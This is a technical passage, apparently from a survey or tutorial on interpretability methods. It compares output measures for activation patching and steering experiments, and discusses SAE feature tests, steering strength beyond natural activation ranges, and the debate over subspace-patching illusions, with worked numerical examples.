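| Logit difference | *z*(Mary) − *z*(John) | Any change to other tokens, and any change that moves both names equally | Nowhere |
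| Log-probability | ln *p*(Mary) | How the remaining probability is divided among other tokens | As *p*(Mary) approaches 1 |
| Probability | *p*(Mary) | The same | As *p*(Mary) approaches 0 or 1 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ *p*<sub>clean</sub>(*t*) · ln[*p*<sub>clean</sub>(*t*) / *p*(*t*)] | Whether a deviation helps or harms the right answer | Close to the clean output |
| Accuracy | 1 if "Mary" has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | Any change that leaves the top token in place | Everywhere except at the threshold |

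Log-probability can hide large effects because it flattens as the probability approaches 1. If a model chooses only between the two names, raising *p*(Mary) from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the logit difference by 4.6 but the log-probability by only 0.01. KL divergence understates small effects. Near the clean output, it grows roughly with the square of the change in logits, so a component with half the effect on the logits gets about a quarter of the score.

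### One patch, five verdicts

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: "Mary", "John" and "the". Their logits, in that order, are (5, 2, 1) in the clean run and (2, 5, 1) in the corrupted run. A researcher denoises one component, and the patched run gives logits of (0, 0, 4).

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Share of gap restored (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0.50 |
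| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.07 | −3.07 | −4.04 | −0.32 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.018 | −0.03 |
| KL divergence from clean | 0 | 2.67 | 3.69 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The component is half sufficient for the behaviour when measured by logit difference, but restoring it made the output worse when measured by probability, log-probability or KL divergence. The results differ because the patch lowered the logit for "John" by 5 and the logit for "Mary" by only 2, which removed the preference for "John" but gave "the" 96% of the probability. It would be correct to report that the patch removes the wrong preference, but not that it partly restores the right answer.

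Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit difference is particularly prone to this false positive. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately tends to lower that logit more than the right answer's. On a symmetric pair like this one, a patch that gives both names equal logits scores *R* = 0.5. They recommend checking the two logits separately, which would expose the problem here.

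In a noising experiment, by contrast, damage to the model counts as evidence of necessity on all three measures, and logit difference exaggerates it least. If noising a component in the clean run had produced the same logits, (0, 0, 4), *N* would be 0.50 by logit difference, 1.03 by probability and 1.38 by KL divergence. When an intervention may have broken the model, researchers therefore have most reason to distrust logit difference in claims of sufficiency, and the other two measures in claims of necessity.

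### The case for logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when measures disagree. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and apart from LayerNorm, the logit difference is a linear function of that stream. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. Its effect on probability depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

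When many components each add a little, the one that happens to push the answer over the threshold may get all the credit under a discrete measure such as accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda show the effect by patching GPT-2 medium layer by layer on a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, its probability jumps around layer 17, and the logit difference rises only modestly at that point. A researcher looking for the layer where the answer emerges could name a different one depending on the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy better suited to confirming a finished circuit, when the question is whether the model gets the answer right.

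Logit difference also lets the researcher exclude parts of the task. Zhang and Nanda point out that the subtraction cancels the contribution of a head that raises the logits of all names.

The researcher still has to choose which wrong answer's logit to subtract. With four options, a component may help by lowering the logit of a wrong option that the comparison leaves out. For every patch, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead measures how the right option's logit changes relative to the mean of all four. Alongside this graded measure, it records a discrete one, whether the patch makes the right option's logit the highest.

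### Where probability changed the findings

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the measure matters in practice by extending their factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL to every token position. They again restored five MLP layers at a time, and summed the effects over all layers. They then compared the total at the last subject token, where Meng and colleagues had located the recall of facts, with the total at the middle subject tokens.

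With Gaussian noise as the corruption, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the last token mattered more when measured by probability but less by logit difference. With token replacement, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last token mattered more on both measures, but its advantage was much smaller by logit difference.

The nonlinear relation between logits and probability can produce such a reversal by itself. In an invented example, the model chooses between two tokens and starts with a logit difference of −4, which gives the correct token a probability of 0.018. Restoring one layer at the last token adds 4 to the logit difference, and restoring any one of three layers at a middle token adds 2. Summed over layers, the effect in logits is larger at the middle token (6 against 4). In probability, the layer at the last token adds 0.48 and the three at the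 middle token add about 0.10 each, so the effect is larger at the last token (0.48 against 0.30). Probability gives more weight to an effect concentrated in one place, so it tends to make a behaviour look more localised than logit difference does. This may explain part of the result in GPT-2 XL, although Zhang and Nanda did not test it.

The probability measure also missed one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, head 11.10. The corrupted run, in which "Mary" replaced the second "John", gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. Because a probability can't go below zero, no head could score lower than −0.03. The threshold for detection was two standard deviations below the average head, or −0.027, so a head had to remove almost all of the remaining probability to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022. When the corruption was noise instead, the starting probability was 0.13,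 and the measure detected both negative heads.

A stronger corruption made the problem worse. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the original answer's probability started at 0.0005, and neither negative head was detectable from probability, though both still were from logit difference. They advise against using probability for this reason. Probability would also understate the effect of a negative head in a noising experiment on a confident model. If "Mary" already has a probability of 0.99, removing a head that suppresses it can add at most 0.01.

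### The case for KL divergence

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. In the three-token example it detected the rise of "the", and it would also detect a circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. It is therefore useful for testing whether a circuit reproduces the model, not only whether it solves the task.

A drawback of KL divergence is that it also counts changes unrelated to the claim. Suppose noising a head changes the logits for "Mary", "John" and a non-name token from (5, 2, 1) to (5, 2, 5). The preference for "Mary" over "John" is the same, so *N* is 0 by logit difference, but it is 0.22 by KL divergence and 0.50 by probability. The head affects whether a name comes next, but a researcher could take the higher scores to mean that it is necessary for choosing between the names.

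It also matters which run serves as the reference. Some searches measure how far a patched run has moved from the corrupted output. On the first example, that distance is 3.69, more than the distance of 2.67 between the corrupted and clean runs, so the harmful patch would appear to do more than restore the behaviour completely. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which traces how steering changes refusal, identifies this weakness and proposes a directional KL divergence:

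DirKL = KL(corrupted ‖ patched) − KL(clean ‖ patched)

The score rises as the output moves away from the corrupted distribution and towards the clean one. The paper used it to check results based on logit difference and found that the two performed similarly. Some of that similarity is built in. Writing out both terms, the logarithms of the patched probabilities reduce to logits, which leaves

DirKL = constant + Σ [*p*<sub>clean</sub>(*t*) − *p*<sub>corrupted</sub>(*t*)] · *z*<sub>patched</sub>(*t*)

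DirKL is a weighted logit difference. In the three-token example, "the" has the same probability in the clean and corrupted runs, so its weight is zero and DirKL is exactly 0.89 times the ordinary logit difference. The harmful patch would therefore still score as half restored. DirKL is more informative when the probabilities of many tokens change between the two runs, because it then includes tokens that the researcher did not think to compare.

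### Scoring a whole circuit

For circuits, the choice of measure depends on whether the researcher wants to explain good performance or the model's actual behaviour. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore splits faithfulness into two scores. Both use the circuit's logit difference as a share of the full model's, measured from a baseline with every component ablated, and combine the results over many circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds components that help performance. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is best at 0, where the circuit's logit difference equals the full model's.

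A circuit that leaves out negative components can get a high CPR and a poor CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find what makes a model perform well, and CMD to explain the full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. Claims about what a system is really doing are closer to CMD's purpose. But CMD still compares only the chosen answers. Suppose the logits for the correct name, the incorrect name and a token that isn't a name are (5, 2, 1) in the full model and (3, 0, 9) in the circuit. Both have a logit difference of 3 between the names, although the circuit's top output would not be a name.

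Every normalised score also depends on its denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If that gap is only 0.1, an accidental change of 0.05 counts as restoring half the behaviour. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small gaps before averaging, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. This makes the average more stable, but the result applies only to prompts where the two runs clearly differ.

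### From the next token to a written answer

All five measures, as defined above, describe a single next-token prediction. That is enough for the IOI task, because the behaviour is one word. But a model that answers in sentences may start with "Sure" or "The", and the logits for the answer letters at that point may not match the answer it goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two on a multiple-choice knowledge test. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the option with the highest first-token score differed from the option in the written answer 51.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 41.0% by written answers and 34.9% by first-token scores. Llama2-7b-Chat is an old model, but the mismatch can arise whenever the prompt does not force the answer into the first token.

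Sampling is another source of disagreement. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which studies whether models use people's correct pronouns, derives a minimum probability that a score based on token probabilities will differ from one based on generated text. This minimum depends on how much more likely the top next token is than the others.

A necessity verdict can reverse when the model can reason in writing before it answers. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studies how vision-language models recognise that two scenes share a relation and not merely an object. Setting the three strongest "relational" heads of Gemma-4-26B to zero reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. When the same ablated model reasoned in writing first, its accuracy returned to 100%. The heads are necessary for answering immediately, but the model can do the task without them by reasoning in writing.

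Researchers can extend the measures to several tokens. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), which notes that nearly all such research uses one-token outputs, gives two versions of KL divergence. Next-token patching adds up the divergence at each position, always supplying the expected earlier tokens. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole sequences. For two tokens, with *P* for the original model and *Q* for the patched one, the joint version is

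KL(*P*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ‖ *Q*(*t*<sub>1</sub>)) + E<sub>*t*<sub>1</sub>~*P*</sub>[KL(*P*(*t*<sub>2</sub> | *t*<sub>1</sub>) ‖ *Q*(*t*<sub>2</sub> | *t*<sub>1</sub>))]

The expectation covers every first token the original model might produce, so long sequences require a lot of compute. Even this version evaluates the patched model on text that the original model would write. If the patch leads the model to a first word that the original would rarely produce, and everything after that goes wrong, the measure gives those continuations little weight. Seeing how they turn out requires generating text with the patch in place.

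Another measure compares two complete replies. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copies one layer's activations between a base model and a version trained on human preferences, then measures the log-probability of a preferred reply minus that of a rejected one. This measure uses every token of both replies, but it still only compares texts that someone supplied. A patch can make the preferred reply *e*<sup>10</sup> times as likely as the rejected one while the model remains almost certain to write neither.

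The choice of tokens to score also determines which part of an action the experiment tests. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent issues commands such as "mv" followed by a file name, and the measure is the log-probability of the command's three tokens. Patching the last token of the prompt changed only the probability of "mv", while patching the command's own tokens changed only the probability of the file name. In Qwen3-8B, these parts made up 0.27 and 0.73 of the effect. Scoring only the first token would have shown where the model selects "mv" but not how it selects the file name.

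### From tokens to outcomes

Claims about what a system is trying to do usually concern a long series of actions, over which small effects can accumulate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model in which each step succeeds with probability *p* and one error ruins the task. The probability of completing *t* steps is then *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, so a system can complete about ln *s* / ln *p* steps with probability *s*.

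A system that gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.99 completes 50 steps 61% of the time. With *p* = 0.97, it does so 22% of the time, and the length it can complete half the time falls from 69 steps to 23. If each step is a choice between two tokens, these probabilities correspond to logit differences of about 4.6 and 3.5. Suppose noising a component lowers the logit difference by that amount, on an input pair whose logit difference runs from +4.6 to −4.6. The component then has *N* = 0.12, and most searches would discard it, even though noising it would cut the 50-step completion rate by almost two thirds.

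This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues show that assuming independence is too optimistic for many models. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and fell further when the researchers inserted mistakes into earlier turns. Past mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering. An agent that checks its own work could also recover from an error, so the true loss may be larger or smaller than *p*<sup>*t*</sup> predicts.

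A large effect on one token can also leave the outcome almost unchanged. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to start its answers to grade-school maths problems with its 20th most likely first token instead of its most likely one. The 20th token had an average probability of 0.000013, compared with 0.653 for the most likely token, a ratio of about 50,000. Yet accuracy fell only from 87.69% to 85.41%. An activation patch that produced the same switch would have to change the logit difference between the two tokens by about 11, and KL divergence at that position would be very large. Almost none of that shift matters for a claim about solving maths problems, but it might matter for a claim about how the model expresses itself, since Kim and No also found that the rest of the text changed.

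The direct way to measure a system's behavior is to let it finish the task. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) does this with messages to an agent, but the same procedure would suit activation edits. It replays a recorded attempt up to step *t*, intervenes, lets the agent continue to the end, and subtracts the original task score from the new one. An intervention can't raise the score of an attempt that already earned full marks, and every guidance method tested lowered the average score of successful attempts. A test of whether a component is sufficient for success therefore has to start from failed attempts.

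Completed runs also vary for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can affect the total, and changing the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) changes that order. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that in bf16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by token 20 the two runs were on different tokens in 25% of cases. In 32-bit arithmetic, no output changed. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that one reasoning model's accuracy on a competition maths test varied with hardware and batch size, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

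A patched run that ends differently from the original is, by itself, weak evidence that the patch caused the difference. The researcher also needs repeated runs without the patch, on the same hardware and settings, to know how often the outcome changes without it. This variation between runs is usually too small to matter for a single forward pass, but over thousands of tokens it can be as large as the effect under study.

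### Model judges

Some behaviours, such as flattery or caution, have no answer key or task score, so researchers commonly use a second language model to rate each output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have tested steering mostly on multiple-choice questions, and calls for measures that also cover text quality, coherence and side effects.

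*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared multiple-choice results with free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 for how well they matched the target behaviour. The steering method that did best on multiple choice was also best on most of the free-form datasets and second best on the others. This supports using multiple choice to rank methods, but it is weaker evidence that a given method produces the behaviour. The main score is the difference between steering towards the behaviour and steering away from it, so a direction that suppresses the behaviour when steering away but does nothing when steering towards it would still get a positive score.

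A single rating can also combine qualities that a claim needs to separate. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) has its judge give 0 if the behaviour is absent, 1 if it is partly present, and 2 if it is clearly present and the text is fluent. A fluent answer that shows some of the behaviour and a garbled answer that shows all of it could plausibly both get a 1. The paper therefore also reports the change in perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is to a language model, and tests prompts where the behaviour would be out of place. A high score on those prompts would suggest that the intervention forces the behaviour everywhere. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) similarly has GPT-4o-mini score each output on two scales.

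A judge can fail on unusual text, which interventions often produce. Validating it therefore requires comparing its ratings with human ratings on outputs from patched or steered models as well as on ordinary answers. Preferably, the comparison should also include some outputs from random interventions of the same size.

### When the measures agree

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating many measures, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and they regard agreement among them as stronger evidence than any one result. Agreement rules out some errors. For example, if a denoising patch raises the logit difference, the probability of "Mary" and the accuracy, and lowers the KL divergence from the clean run's output, then the patch has done more than damage the model's preference for "John".

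Agreement between two measures adds more when they could easily have disagreed. Logit difference and DirKL overlap by construction. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a more demanding comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, between KL divergence over the output and the similarity of an internal state to a reference vector. The two measures gave nearly identical maps of important heads and neurons, which the paper takes as validation of its internal measure. But the comparison covers only one task, and an internal measure can't replace the output in general. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of an agent's internal state predicted how decisively it would choose an action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Yet adding a direction associated with a particular action, at the same place as the readout, produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random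 direction did.

A fault in the intervention also affects every measure taken from the same run. If an unnatural activation produces "Mary" through a pathway the model never normally uses, as in Liu and Chen's experiments, the logit difference, the probability and the accuracy will all look right. Good scores on several measures don't identify a unique mechanism either, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found many different circuits that performed almost equally well. To rule out these errors, the researcher has to change the intervention or repeat the search.

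Agreement between next-token measures also doesn't show what the system will do when it can write or act for longer. Logit difference, probability and accuracy could all have indicated that the three relational heads were necessary for Gemma-4-26B's direct answers, and the ablated model would still have answered every question correctly after reasoning in writing.

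## What steering shows, and what it does not

The choice of input pair and output measure affects steering experiments as much as patching experiments, but steering also requires choosing the size of the edit. Steering adds a direction *v*, scaled by a strength *α*, to an activation *h*, giving *h* + *αv*. If *v* has length 1, this raises the activation's coordinate along *v* by *α* and changes nothing else about it.

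Researchers can also denoise one direction instead of a whole component. If the coordinate along *v* is *p*<sub>clean</sub> on the clean sentence and *p*<sub>corrupted</sub> on the corrupted one, the denoised activation is

*h* + (*p*<sub>clean</sub> − *p*<sub>corrupted</sub>)*v*.

This is the steering formula with the strength set by the two sentences, so the coordinate ends up at a value the network itself produced. In ordinary steering, researchers often try several strengths and keep one that changes the output. That strength can push the coordinate far outside its natural range, meaning the values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs. The push may then change the output through computations that never respond to the direction on real inputs, as may also happen with an unnatural replacement value.

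### Four claims about a feature

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) separates four claims researchers make about a feature and gives each its own test.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature's value differs between inputs with and without the concept | Compare its values on new inputs |
| Control | Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Steer, and report how the value reached compares with the natural range |
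| Sufficiency | The feature's natural values reproduce the behaviour | Installation |
| Use | The model's own computation depends on the feature | Removal and downstream rescue |

Let *c*<sub>1</sub> be an input that produces the behaviour and *c*<sub>0</sub> a matched input that does not. Installation copies the feature's value from *c*<sub>1</sub> into *c*<sub>0</sub>, and removal copies the value from *c*<sub>0</sub> into *c*<sub>1</sub>. With *c*<sub>1</sub> as the clean input, the installation score is the sufficiency effect *R* for a single feature and the removal score is the necessity effect *N*, except that Che and Li average over all pairs before dividing.

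Downstream rescue starts from *c*<sub>1</sub>. The researcher edits an earlier layer so that both the feature and the behaviour change, then restores the feature's natural value further on while the earlier edit stays in place. If *Y* is the behaviour on the unedited input, *Y*<sub>U</sub> the behaviour under the earlier edit alone and *Y*<sub>U+R</sub> the behaviour after the restoration,

Rescue = E[*Y*<sub>U+R</sub> − *Y*<sub>U</sub>] / E[*Y* − *Y*<sub>U</sub>].

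Che and Li measure the strength of the evidence that a model uses a feature by the larger of two effects, removal and rescue, because removing a redundant feature may have little effect while rescue still reveals its use. Use in this sense is broader than necessity, since a model can use a feature it does not need.

### The "unknown entity" feature

Che and Li's main case concerns two features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its value measures how much of that direction the activation contains. Ferrando and colleagues reported in 2025 that one feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B is more active on the names of films, cities, songs and basketball players that the model has no information about, and another is more active on names it has information about.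 They also found that steering with the first, the "unknown entity" feature, makes the model decline to answer questions.

Che and Li reproduced the published evidence. On 800 entities not used to choose the features, the unknown-entity feature ranked an unknown name above a known one roughly three times in four. They then added the feature's direction at the entity's name and at every later token of the prompt, at about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Over 400 questions about unknown entities, the model's abstention rate (saying that it doesn't know, declining, or rejecting the question's premise) rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. A language model labelled the answers and agreed well with two human annotators. The original study's keyword matching would have given a steered rate of 92.3%.

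To test whether the effect depended on steering strength, Che and Li set the feature to fixed values at the entity's last token only, using 400 new questions. On unedited inputs, the feature's value had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The natural target was near the 95th percentile of these values, and the high target was the value that the published steering reaches.

| Edit | Tokens edited | Value reached | Abstention before | Abstention after |
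|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published steering | The entity's last token to the end of the prompt | About 118 | 33.0% | 79.0% |
| High value | The entity's last token | About 117 | 37.0% | 49.0% |
| Natural value | The entity's last token | About 15.5 | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The last two rows give the fair comparison because they differ only in the value. The high value added 12.0 percentage points, and the natural value added 1.5 (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The published steering added 46 points, but it was also applied at more tokens, so the drop from 46 points to 1.5 can't be attributed to staying in the natural range alone. These runs also don't show what a natural value would do at all of those tokens at once.

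The known-entity feature failed a different kind of test, activation patching. Gemma answers more questions correctly when they use a common name, as in "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?", than when they use a rare alias ("BFP4F"). The difference was 11.2 percentage points over 500 pairs, and the feature is also more active on the common names. Copying the whole residual stream vector at the name token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The relevant information was therefore present at that token, but the feature did not carry it.

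Che and Li also exchanged each feature's values between 148 matched prompts about known and unknown entities. Installing the unknown-entity feature transferred 0.12 of the natural difference in abstention, and removing it eliminated 0.07. Installing the known-entity feature transferred 0.05, and removing it eliminated 0.20. All four intervals include zero, but they are wide, with upper ends of 0.29 and 0.39 for removal. The results rule out either feature accounting for most of the difference at this token, but either could still account for a modest part.

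### When installation and removal disagree

A weak result for one SAE feature could mean that the autoencoder has captured the concept badly. Che and Li therefore repeated the tests in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B with a direction they computed without the autoencoder, by subtracting the model's average activation on known entities from its average on unknown ones. They also tested 147 features that earlier work had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using nouns that had not been used to select the features.

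| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known–unknown direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, known–unknown direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Pythia, agreement features | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Llama abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and on 299 of 400 about unknown ones. Setting the direction to its value for unknown entities raised the first number to 280, but removing the direction lowered the second only to 287. At this token, the direction is almost sufficient for abstention and hardly necessary, as one would expect from an OR structure or from self-repair. The pattern was reversed in Gemma, where removing the direction eliminated most of the difference in abstention between known and unknown entities, but installing it produced only about a quarter of that difference, so the behaviour seems to need something else as well.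 Either test alone would have led a researcher to opposite conclusions about the two models.

The agreement features are the strongest case, although part of their score comes from their location in the model. The 147 features cover the residual stream after each of Pythia-70M's six layers, at the token from which the model predicts the verb. The last site feeds directly into the logits, so any edit that captures the singular–plural difference there should score highly in both directions. The result still shows that the chosen features capture that difference on new nouns. Random feature sets matched for size and firing rate moved the logit difference by at most 0.65, out of a natural difference of 7.32.

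The scores also depend on how the researcher sets a feature's value. An SAE computes the value with its encoder weights and adds the feature back with its decoder weights. Editing along the decoder directions gave the scores in the table. Che and Li also searched for an edit that makes the encoder output almost exactly the requested values. This edit matched the values far more closely, but it lowered installation to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56, while removal rose slightly to 0.98. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, so matching the feature values more exactly need not make the state more natural.

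As a positive control, Che and Li tested a refusal direction in Gemma, computed from prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting the activation along this direction to its average on the refusal prompts, at one layer and one token, raised refusals by 29 percentage points. Small edits within the natural range can therefore change behaviour when the direction matters. Removing the direction at the same layer and token had a much weaker effect.

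| Edit to the refusal direction | Where | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Set to the average for answered prompts | One layer, one token | −6 points |
| Set to zero | One layer, one token | −5 points |
| Ablated | Every layer and token | −45 points |

Removing the direction at one place would have little effect, but removing it everywhere would show that the model relies on it heavily.

### Changing a state and pushing an answer

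Checking what the model goes on to compute from an edited value is a stricter test than installation, which only checks whether the behaviour appears. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task in which the right continuation is known for every possible edit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write down the state after each one. The state consists of a tally that ignores the order of the moves and a hidden bit that depends on it, so the model has to keep track of the bit.

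Just after the model wrote the bit, Shih and colleagues edited a set of 16 residual stream dimensions, which they called a register, to represent the opposite value. They left the written text unchanged. If the model computes from the register, its next bit should follow from the edited state, even though the text still gives the original one. On examples where the two states lead to different next bits, the model followed the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other. When they edited random sets of 16 dimensions instead, the figure was about 2%.

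An edit that pushed the model towards writing a particular bit could also score well, and the move-swap test was designed to detect this. If the edited bit is 0, such a push would make the model write 0 whether the next move keeps the bit or flips it, whereas a model that reads the edited state should write 1 when the move flips it. Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and swapped the move. The model's answer matched the move in the prompt more often than it matched the alternative, by 57 percentage points in one version and 68 in the other.

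Shih and colleagues also copied in an activation from another sequence, in which a different bit had followed the same state. In the first version of the task, the model applied the current move in 80% of cases and reproduced the other sequence's continuation in 20%, so the copied activation usually supplied a state rather than a ready-made answer. All three results held in a second model, Mistral-7B.

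This is unusually good evidence that a model computes from an internal value, because the edit's effect depends on a later input that the researcher can vary. But these models had been fine-tuned to write out every state, and few ordinary behaviours have a known rule for what should happen next.

Shih and colleagues then applied weaker tests to function vectors, a widely used form of steering. A function vector is the average output of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. The task was changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and translating English words into Spanish in Llama. The researchers added the vector to prompts whose examples had been scrambled, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". If steering works by recreating the state that correct examples produce, then copying the natural activation from the correct prompt should work at the same layer,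 and the vector should still work when the researchers shrink it to the size of the natural difference.

As a reference, they copied the final token's activation from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one. This edit was bound to succeed because it includes the last layer's activation, which the model uses to make its prediction. The table gives the other effects as shares of this edit's effect, averaged over 64 new prompts per model.

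| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Four other directions at the same strength | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Neither prediction held, so the steering did not work by restoring the activation that correct examples produce at that point. In Qwen, three of the four comparison directions did better than the task's own vector, and only a random direction did clearly worse. In Llama, only the task's own vector helped, which is better evidence that the direction matters but does not show that steering reproduces a natural change.

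Two further tests make the simplest alternative explanations less likely. When Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector again a few layers later, its task-specific effect disappeared, so the model had not turned it into a lasting change within those layers. When they changed which label stood for which answer, the unedited models followed the new labels but the steering effect did not reverse, which counts against the vector being a general "right answer" signal.

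The model may well have a natural state for "translate into Spanish" elsewhere, or spread over several layers, even though the natural activation had a near-zero effect at the tested layer. Later layers could still read the scrambled examples earlier in the prompt, and information about the task may reach the final token only after the tested layer. Shih and colleagues acknowledge this. They also chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results do not show how common the pattern is.

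### The subspace-patching illusion

A patch that sets the activation along one direction to a natural value may not work through a natural mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

They illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden values and copies its input *x* to its output. The first and third hidden values equal *x*, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value therefore varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is constant, though changing it would change the output.

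Suppose a researcher patches from a run with *x* = 5, where the hidden values are (5, 0, 5), into a run with *x* = 1, where they are (1, 0, 1). The chosen direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, weights the first two values equally. The coordinates along it are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run with *x* = 5. But if the researcher copies the first two values in full, the hidden values become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. The difference in the first value determines how far the patch moves the activation along the direction, and part of that move changes the second value, which changes the output.

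In general, the misleading direction has the form

*v* = (*v*<sub>disconnected</sub> + *v*<sub>dormant</sub>)/√2,

where the two inputs differ along the disconnected direction, which nothing downstream reads, and the dormant direction can change the output but has the same value on both inputs. MLP layers offer many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes into a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. Che and Li's edits were in the residual stream, so this construction isn't a direct objection to them.

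On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by optimising the effect of patching it. They found a single direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also showed that a patch along one direction corresponds to a small edit to the model's weights with about the same effect, so editing a fact can succeed in a layer that never stored it.

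Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that the test for an illusion can flag a correct direction. Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that has no effect through the later weights and a part that does, and patch only the second part. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect an illusion. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third hidden value in the small network, which plainly carries the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching along the second part gives an output of 1.8, while patching along the whole direction gives 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

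This counterexample depends on how the vector is scaled. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, and patching along a shorter vector moves the activation less. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the parts to length 1. After rescaling, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so nothing is lost, although they claim that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the right direction does. A network with a single output is too simple for either version of the test to distinguish the two directions.

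Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that does not depend on the counterexample. Real activations vary in directions that have no effect on later layers, because nothing in training prevents this, so an accurate description of what a network represents may include such directions. They treat the patch as revealing the network's hidden causal structure. The small network could equally be described as carrying two extra copies of the input that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components should contain such a pair.

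Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues relied on a measure of how far the logit difference fell, but the patches in MLP layers changed the model's answer to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. The low rate weakens the claim that the patches convincingly imitate a real feature, but an experimenter who looked only at the logit difference could still be misled. The two sides have since worked together, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

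Both sides agree that the patch controls the output, but they disagree about whether it shows something the network normally does. To check, a researcher can compare patching the direction with patching the whole component. If only patching the direction changes the answer, the effect comes from separating values that normally change together.

### The argument for steering over ablation

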